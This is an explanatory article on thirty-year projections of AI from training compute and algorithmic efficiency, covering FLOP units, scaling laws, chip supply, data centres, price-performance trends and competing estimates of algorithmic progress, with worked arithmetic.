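# Thirty-year projections of AI from computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and what could slow the growth

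## What is being projected, and in what units

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence often rest on two trends. Developers put more computing power into their AI systems each year, and researchers find methods that need less of it for the same result. Forecasters estimate the yearly growth factor for each trend, multiply the two and extend the combined trend, in the longest forecasts to the mid-2050s. They then use the result to predict what AI will be able to do, or when a computer could simulate a human brain. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the difficulty lies in determining what the numbers measure and in extending the trends over a period as long as thirty years.

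### FLOP, FLOP/s and training compute

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure a total amount of computation, as kilometres measure distance. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs these operations, like kilometres per hour. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends avoiding it. Confusing the two makes a figure wrong by a factor equal to the number of seconds the machine ran, which is about 32 million for a year.

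Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, shows how to get from a rate to a total. The developer of an image model called iGPT-L reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100-day being one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. Real training runs fall well short of peak, because chips wait for memory and for each other, so Epoch assumes 30 per cent. A day has 86,400 seconds, and therefore

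$$2{,}500 \times (125 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This total is the model's training compute, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system. The definition excludes earlier experiments and failed runs. Because a whole data centre contains many kinds of chip, analysts often measure its capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing capacity.

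One can also count the operations directly. A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training takes about $6N$, because after each prediction the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which costs twice as much as the prediction did. So training on $D$ tokens costs roughly

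$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Running it takes about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, so the total compute used to run it exceeds the training compute after about 4.2 trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who expect heavy use therefore train small models on far more text than would be optimal for training alone, because small models take less compute to run.

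Most projections count only training compute, as do some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which singles out general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* suggests that the assumptions behind such thresholds may be failing as developers shift computation from training models to running them. A forecast based on training compute would also miss any capability that comes from letting a finished model compute for longer.

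### Orders of magnitude and growth rates

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude ($\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$). The unit suits these quantities partly because they are so large and nobody knows them precisely. Epoch grades its estimates by the width of their 90 per cent intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It pieced together its figure for GPT-4 from second-hand reports about hardware and training time, and grades it "speculative".

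Some authors report growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. If a quantity doubles every $T$ months, its yearly factor is

$$g = 2^{12/T}.$$

A doubling time of 16 months means $12/16 = 0.75$ doublings a year, and $2^{0.75} \approx 1.68$, so the quantity grows by 68 per cent a year. To convert growth factors into doublings, Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses the rule that a quantity that improves by a factor $R$ over $\Delta t$ years doubles $\log_2 R / \Delta t$ times a year. A yearly factor of 3 is therefore 1.58 doublings a year, or one every seven and a half months. It can be hard to see from doubling times how far apart two estimates are, because halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. Going from 16 months to 8, for example, raises the factor from 1.68 to 2.83.

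### Scaling laws

The reason anyone projects FLOP at all is that more training compute has, so far, bought better models in a regular way. Researchers measure this through a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in compute, in the best case as

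$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

This relation is a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, and some of the trends stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such relations scaling laws.

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calls this "poor but predictable scaling", which seems fair. Predictability is valuable to a company deciding whether to pay for a very large training run. The essay also acknowledges that the financial value of a better model may rise much faster than the technical measure improves.

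It is less clear how far the line continues. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it must flatten somewhere, because natural language is never perfectly predictable. They estimated that their own equations would contradict each other near $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, or about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. They conjectured that Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-3's training used just under that amount. Forethought estimates that GPT-4's training used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than twenty times that amount, and GPT-4 was plainly better than GPT-3.

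The conjecture depended on the finding that training data should grow much more slowly than model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, overturned that finding, concluding from more than 400 trained models that the two should grow in equal proportion. This invalidated the extrapolated endpoint, though not the regularity itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings.

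### Effective compute

Chinchilla also illustrates the other trend, algorithmic efficiency. Its developers gave it the same training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests because it used the same FLOP more effectively, without new hardware.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. The factor by which the compute falls is the compute-equivalent gain. They calculate that the Chinchilla recipe produced a gain of 2 to 4 for the leading models of the time, depending on their size.

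Effective compute combines the two trends. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. Suppose that in the base year the largest training run uses $10^{24}$ FLOP. Some years later it uses ten times as much, and better methods have cut the compute needed for any given result by a factor of 3. Effective compute has then risen by

$$10 \times 3 = 30,$$

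to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Nobody performed that many operations. The figure is what a developer still using base-year methods would have needed for an equally good model, so it means nothing unless the base year comes with it.

Yearly factors multiply in the same way. Doubling times do not. Their reciprocals add:

$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{effective}}} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{compute}}} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{efficiency}}},$$

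so if compute doubled every 6 months and efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 4.

The multiplication assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. In its newsletter, Epoch AI illustrates this assumption with two parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute, but cautions that real lines may not be parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain vary with compute by writing it as a function $f(C)$, where the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. When they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced, the gain was scale-dependent, rising from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower, more demanding one.

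Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. But as Epoch notes, it does not let a developer reach a new level of capability with the largest budget, so counting the saving as extra effective compute at the frontier would be a mistake.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Popular forecasts tend to mix three questions: how much computing power will exist, what AI will be able to do with it, and when a computer could simulate a brain. The evidence for each is quite different.

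The amount of computing power available depends on money, factories and electricity. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is an adjustable forecast of when someone will train an AI system with transformative effects. It combines investment with price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, after inflation) to estimate the "physical FLOP" available in a given year, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". The number of FLOP a transformative system would need is a separate input, so one can accept all the supply estimates and still reject the estimate of what is needed.

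Lu points out that scaling laws are ratio laws, which relate a change in compute to a change in loss and do not specify how much compute any particular ability requires. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, and they left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) used FLOP/s to estimate how much computing power would suffice to match the human brain's capabilities, because a brain works continuously. Training FLOP is a total, so comparing it with a speed requires further assumptions. His estimate is for a system that does the brain's tasks equally well. A brain emulation, which copies a particular brain's components and dynamics, could need far more computing power. Effective compute is also the wrong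 unit for an emulation, because a better method for training language models doesn't reduce the number of operations in a simulated neuron. Only the physical compute part of the projection applies to emulation.

### Why thirty years is different from five

Constant yearly growth compounds, and over thirty years the results stop resembling anything in ordinary planning.

| Yearly factor | After 5 years | After 30 years |
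|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 2.7 | 143 | $8.7 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 243 | $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ |

If one forecaster assumes growth of 2× a year and another assumes 3×, their projections differ by a factor of less than 8 after five years, which is within the error of many estimates of a single model's training compute. After thirty years, they differ by a factor of about 190,000. Even lowering the yearly factor by 10 per cent, from 3 to 2.7, reduces the thirty-year projection by a factor of 24.

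Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the growth rate. Suppose a forecaster overestimates today's largest training run by a factor of 31, the limit of Epoch's loosest grade. If training compute grows 3× a year, every milestone arrives about three years later than forecast, however distant it is. An error in the growth rate shifts distant milestones by more than near ones. For example, a billion-fold increase takes 19 years at 3× a year and 30 years at 2×.

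Diminishing returns make the 190,000-fold gap in compute somewhat less important. If Kaplan's exponent held over the whole range, which it cannot, the loss of one forecaster's models would be only about 1.8 times that of the other's. This is limited reassurance, because how much a given reduction in loss improves capability is still an open question.

Compounding a proposed annual rate over several years is also a quick way to check it, because a rate that seems modest for one year can imply a total gain that is hard to explain. Epoch's newsletter applies this check to an efficiency gain of 10× a year. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, would differ a million-fold in efficiency, although their algorithms do not look that different.

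Computation also takes energy, which Lu expresses as the amount of computation divided by the efficiency with which hardware and software deliver it. At fixed efficiency, a rich company might conceivably buy the 32 times more energy needed for 32 times the computation, but a billion times the computation would take a billion times the energy. Even the lower row of growth in the table therefore depends on engineers doubling the computation they get from each joule many times over thirty years.

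## How fast physical computing power has grown

The training compute a developer can apply depends on how many chips it buys, how fast they are, how well it uses them and how long it leaves them running. Forecasts usually start from money, so the formula is most useful with dollars in it:

$$C = H \times P \times U \times T$$

$C$ is training compute in FLOP, $H$ is the purchase price of the chips, $P$ is price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar, $U$ is utilisation (the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve) and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. *The Transistor Cliff*, Sarah Constantin's 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, gives the same formula with the number of chips times the speed of each in place of $H \times P$.

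For example, Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. In 16-bit arithmetic that comes to $8.75 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. A billion dollars of chips running for 100 days at 30 per cent of peak speed would therefore perform

$$10^9 \times (8.75 \times 10^{10}) \times 0.3 \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

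This is a little under half of the computing power used in the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

The developer still owns the chips after 100 days, so the run itself did not cost a billion dollars. Analysts usually charge a run only for the part of the hardware's working life that it uses up. If chips last $L$ seconds, the hardware cost of a run is $M = H \times T / L$, and substituting this into the formula gives

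$$C = M \times P \times U \times L.$$

A training run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, so growth in training cost already includes growth in run length. A forecaster who multiplies the two growth rates counts run length twice.

### Measured growth rates

The first four rates in the table below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The others come from Epoch's separate analyses of training runs and data centres.

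| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 | 4–6× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | not stated | not stated |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | not stated |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 2023–2025 | 1.36–1.66× |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | since 2020 | 1.3–1.5× |
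| Utilisation | 1.1× | since 2018 | 1.0–1.2× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 | not stated |

The figure for training compute covers language models that ranked among the five largest of their time, and other selections of models give somewhat different growth rates. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4× a year since 2010 in a broader set of models. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4–5× a year and found signs that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to about 4× a year since. Training compute for notable language models grew by up to 9× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but for the largest of them it grew by only about 5× a year. So 5× is reasonable for recent language models and slightly high for AI in general.

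Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three of the factors behind the growth in training compute for large models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. These multiply to about 3.6×, less than the 4.2× that Epoch measured for training compute directly, because the three trends come from different subsets of models. The discrepancy disappeared when Epoch used only models with data on all three factors, for which the product grew 4.3× a year. The increase in chips per run accounted for about 40 per cent of the growth, measured in logarithms.

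Data on closed models become scarce after early 2025. There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of any closed model released in 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check whether their largest runs are still growing 5× a year.

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or growth of about 4× a year. That is close to the trend in training compute, but the chips also serve customers and run experiments, so OpenAI's largest training run could have grown more slowly than its total capacity.

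The other measure is an upper limit based on the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30 per cent utilisation the site could perform about $10^{28}$ FLOP in nine months, twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. A run this large would occupy the whole site, which several companies use.

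### Factors that cannot keep growing

Nine months is also about the longest that a training run should last. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, or can wait for better chips and methods and train for less time. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, and the developer has to commit to both at the start. A run that begins $t$ years before the deadline then achieves effective compute proportional to

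$$t\,e^{-gt},$$

which is greatest when $t = 1/g$. Epoch AI uses growth of 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency and 1.35× for price-performance, so $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends widens this to between 6 and 14 months. Frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027 if they continued to lengthen at 1.4× a year, although the 90 per cent interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

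After that, run length no longer adds to growth. Removing its factor of 1.4 from the 5× annual growth leaves about 3.6× a year, unless developers add chips faster. Slower technical progress would make longer runs worthwhile, because developers would gain less by waiting, but it would also lower the projection.

Utilisation has an even clearer limit, because chips cannot exceed their peak speed. A developer that starts at 30 per cent can gain at most a factor of 3.3. The trend of 1.1× a year, which Epoch estimated from only 22 models, would reach that limit in under 13 years. It would probably stall sooner, because chips spend more time exchanging data as their number grows. The Asterisk essay put achieved utilisation at 30–75 per cent at best.

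The same essay raised the concern that slow memory would limit training much more severely. Over twenty years, the speed at which memory could deliver data had risen 30-fold, while the peak speed of processors had risen 90,000-fold. If that continued, and developers let memory transfers take at most twice as long as they did then, training compute could grow by no more than 3× by 2030. This has already proved wrong, since Grok 4's estimated compute is about 25 times Forethought's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model when the essay came out. Memory has grown along with the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has risen 4.1× a year.

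Spending can keep growing, but much more slowly than it has. The dashboard doesn't explain how it estimated that training costs rise 3.5× a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which spread the cost of each computing cluster over the training period, found 2.4×, with about half the spending going to the main chips and the rest to other hardware and energy. The higher figure fits the rest of the dashboard better, since $3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$, close to the 5× growth in training compute. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two rates cover different periods and one of them may have been inferred from the compute trend.

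Neither rate could last for thirty years. At 3.5× a year, a run that costs \$500 million today would cost about \$138 trillion in ten years, more than the world economy now produces in a year. At 2.4×, the cost would pass that level a few years later. Once AI spending reaches the largest share of the economy that investors will fund, it can grow only as fast as the economy does.

### Chip supply and the largest developers

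The largest developers could run short of chips to buy before they run out of money. Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips sold each quarter, largely from company revenues, and converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The estimates vary a good deal in quality. Epoch puts sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024 at 681,000, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. Its estimate for Google's TPU v6e, which Google at the time used itself or rented out, is 40,000 for the previous quarter, with a range of 16,000 to 72,000. Epoch cautions against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally.

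The computing power of chips sold each quarter rose about 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI finds some sign that growth is still slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, show up in the data. However, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

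These figures are for new chips. The total in use has grown faster, roughly tripling in 2025, but that difference should not last. If additions grow by a constant factor each year, the total eventually grows by the same factor, because newer chips come to make up most of it.

Training compute has therefore been growing about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers did this by using a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot rise above 100 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 80 per cent within five years.

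If the largest training run grew 5× a year and world computing capacity grew 2.5×, a single run would need every AI chip on Earth in a little over eight years. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, enough for $1.5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in a year at 30 per cent utilisation. Grok 4's training took about 0.3 per cent of that, and at these growth rates the largest run's share would double each year. The real limit would come much earlier, because developers also need chips for experiments and customers, and they compete with one another.

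From then on, training compute can grow only as fast as chip supply, which depends on investment and price-performance. Large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying this growth by that of price-performance gives $1.7 \times 1.49 \approx 2.5$, the yearly rate at which chip sales have been growing. Epoch expects AI investment to approach \$1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. Even if factories could expand quickly enough, investors would have to more than double that sum every year for computing power to keep growing 4× a year. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

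### The largest data centres

Individual sites have grown faster than chip supply because companies are concentrating more chips in one place. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project tracks these sites with satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of the largest site rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026, and had passed a million by November. Epoch AI calculates that this figure has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

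The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, more slowly than the record for computing capacity. The difference implies that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rises by about 1.4× a year, so most of the growth in computing capacity has come from drawing more electricity.

Companies' announced plans suggest slower growth ahead. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the present record, which implies a doubling about every eleven months. Epoch's list of future sites is incomplete, and a company could still announce a larger one. But a site of that size takes about two years to build, so there is little time left to start one and finish it by then.

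### Price-performance and Moore's law

Of the four factors in the formula, only price-performance might grow quickly for decades. Epoch AI measures it for all the AI chips sold in a quarter:

$$P_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, s_i\, b_i}{\sum_i n_i\, p_i}$$

For each type of chip $i$, $n$ is the number sold, $s$ its peak speed in operations per second, $b$ the number of bits per operation and $p$ its price after inflation. The data cover 24 chips over twelve quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the data rises 49 per cent a year, but price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one change of generation are weak evidence for a thirty-year trend.

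Other evidence gives similar rates. Epoch's earlier work on a wider set of machine-learning hardware found growth of 35 per cent a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and performs about 200 times as many bit-operations. It is therefore 37 times more cost-effective, which over nine years is again growth of 49 per cent a year.

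These rates are close to that of Moore's law, the trend that dominated computing long before deep learning. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on the most economical chip was doubling at regular intervals. The law is usually stated as a doubling every two years, or growth of 1.41× a year. At exactly that rate, transistors per dollar would have increased about eight-million-fold from 1965 to 2011. AI chips have therefore improved at a fairly ordinary pace for the industry. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.49× a year explains about a quarter of the 5× annual growth in training compute, and most of the rest came from spending more.

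But the source of the improvement has changed. Smaller transistors used to be both faster and cheaper. The Asterisk essay points out that clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations, have been flat since 2004. According to figures it cites from the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. Manufacturers still fit more transistors on each chip, but if these figures are right, the extra transistors make the chip more expensive. Much of the later gain in price-performance must then have come from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor.

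One way to increase computing power is to use less precise numbers. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits, and neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic well. Going from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4 gives about a factor of 8. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, so lower precision could add at most another factor of 4, assuming that models still train properly.

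Published trends differ in whether they count the gain from lower precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves it out by holding precision at 32 bits. Epoch's measure of price-performance multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no improvement. Estimates of training compute usually count an 8-bit operation as one FLOP, the same as a 32-bit one, so some of their past growth comes from lowering precision, which developers can do only a few more times.

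Specialised circuits have also made chips faster, but this gain is limited. The P100 had no units dedicated to multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's time. Nvidia introduced these units with the V100 in 2017. Google's third-generation TPU, designed for machine learning from the start, was two to four times as fast as the V100 even though its transistors were larger. The essay in Asterisk estimated that specialisation might increase speed by a factor of 10 at most, because once a chip does little besides multiply matrices, designers have few unrelated circuits left to remove.

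Paying less for chips could produce one more such gain. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the price-performance of the GB300, but Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia, including Nvidia's large profit margin. If buyers generally moved to in-house chips, or Nvidia faced stiffer competition, average price-performance would rise without any advance in technology, but only until profit margins reached zero.

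Growth over decades therefore has to come from the transistors themselves. Manufacturers can try to make them smaller, cheaper or more energy-efficient, or stack them in layers. The Asterisk essay projected that stacking and related designs would increase density at least tenfold by 2030. But stacked layers are harder to cool, and extra transistors are of little use if running them all would overheat the chip.

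## How fast algorithms have become more efficient

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement extra computing power alone would have produced, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital. This remainder also includes any errors in the other measurements, which is one reason published estimates range from less than 2× to 60× a year.

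### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

The more direct method is to choose a test and a target score, then list the models that reach that score, with their release dates and training compute. The researcher keeps each model that used less compute than every earlier one on the list, and fits a line through those models with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach the score falls.

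In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation was needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. By 2019, according to Gundlach and colleagues, developers could match it with 44 times fewer FLOP. Lu uses this as a historical rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing about 1.7× a year.

The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of images correctly, roughly AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. At 84 per cent it halved every 5.4 months, and at 88 per cent every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Few models reach the highest scores, so a couple of releases close together can greatly change the estimated halving time.

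The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper applies the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. It calculates a separate rate for each level of the index. The median of these rates is 16× a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted more is 57×. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

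The individual rates in the full version of the post run from 2.1× a year to about 30,000×. The highest rate comes from models released within seven months of each other, and extending a few months' change to a full year magnifies any noise. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Naively extended to a year, that is a $5^{12}$-fold improvement, or 240 million times.

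One reader of MIRI's post objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and got 44× and 16×, after which the reader withdrew this objection but still distrusted a method with such scattered results. The reader also pointed out that developers of later models are more likely to tune them to benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run. Even so, the reader predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall roughly 13-fold over the next year, and the author thought that quite likely.

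MIRI's figure is for catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's capabilities falls. Developers who are catching up know that the capability is achievable and can distil the leading model, so neither 16× nor 60× is suitable for calculating the effective compute of the world's largest training run.

### Fitting performance to compute and date

The alternative is to use all the models, including those that set no record. In its simplest form, the researcher assumes that

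$$S = k \ln C + r\,t + \text{constant},$$

where $S$ is performance, $C$ is training compute and $t$ is the release date in years. Fitting this to the data gives $k$, which measures how much compute helps, and $r$, the yearly improvement at fixed compute. Multiplying compute by $e^{r/k}$ would also raise performance by $r$, so $e^{r/k}$ is the yearly gain in efficiency.

In a 2024 study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model, which treats parameters and training data separately, to data from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. The standard estimate is therefore 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the period at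 about 22,000×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2–6× a year. Epoch later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×.

A statistical model by Erdil and Besiroglu estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance in image classification every 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45 per cent of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45 per cent to better algorithms and 10 per cent to more data.

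Language models soon outgrow the tests that researchers set them, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 38 benchmarks on a common scale. They assumed that model $m$ scores

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(S_m - D_b)\big)$$

on benchmark $b$, where $S_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the 1,324 scores of 179 models were enough to compare even models that had no test in common.

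They then estimated $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, which gave an average $k$ of 0.168. The most capable models improved by 0.297 a year beyond what their compute could explain, so the yearly gain is

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The weak point in this estimate is $k$, which is based on four models in each family. Using only LLaMA 2 gives an efficiency gain of 4× a year, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50× a year.

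Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, gave a best guess in Epoch's newsletter in February 2026 that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. His guess includes post-training, the later stages in which a model learns skills such as following instructions and reasoning at length. Developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training to fit a trend, so Ho relied on judgement, and he warns that his guess could change from one day to the next. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2–5× a year.

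| Estimate | Models | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | images, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not stated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, statistical model | images | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | text, many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | text, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
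| MIRI, catch-up only | text, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |

Two other figures are close to the standard estimate of about 3× a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, argues that this agreement is a coincidence. The first figure comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which cites evidence that the price of reaching a fixed score with openly available models fell about 3× a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. This is the price of running models, and the forum essay attributes most of the fall to distillation. The second figure is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was rising about 4× a year. The forum essay suggests that his figure includes the work of keeping chips busy as clusters grow. That work raises utilisation, which is already a factor in training compute, so a forecaster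 who also counted it as algorithmic progress would count it twice.

### Whitfill's objection

The statistical method treats models released at the same time as equally well designed, apart from random differences. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines what happens if this assumption is wrong. If developers with better methods tend to use less compute, small training runs look surprisingly good, and the researcher underestimates how much compute helps. Since the rate of progress is $r/k$, underestimating $k$ makes progress look too fast. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the researcher overestimates $k$ and progress looks too slow.

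Experiments that vary the amount of training data while keeping the method fixed avoid this bias, so they can help show which error is more likely. They suggest that extra data helps far more than the 2024 study estimates. In a rough calculation, Whitfill finds that the study overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. At the corrected rate, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and ten years of progress would reduce them about 3-fold instead of 20,000-fold. Whitfill regards this as weak evidence.

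Ho concedes that the objection could be devastating for his paper. He still thinks a gain of several times a year is plausible, because estimates by different methods are all consistent with it. The benchmark-stitching study addresses the objection more directly by estimating $k$ from models that share a recipe, so differences in quality between developers can't distort the result. Its central estimate is higher than the one Whitfill criticised, but it is based on only three families of models.

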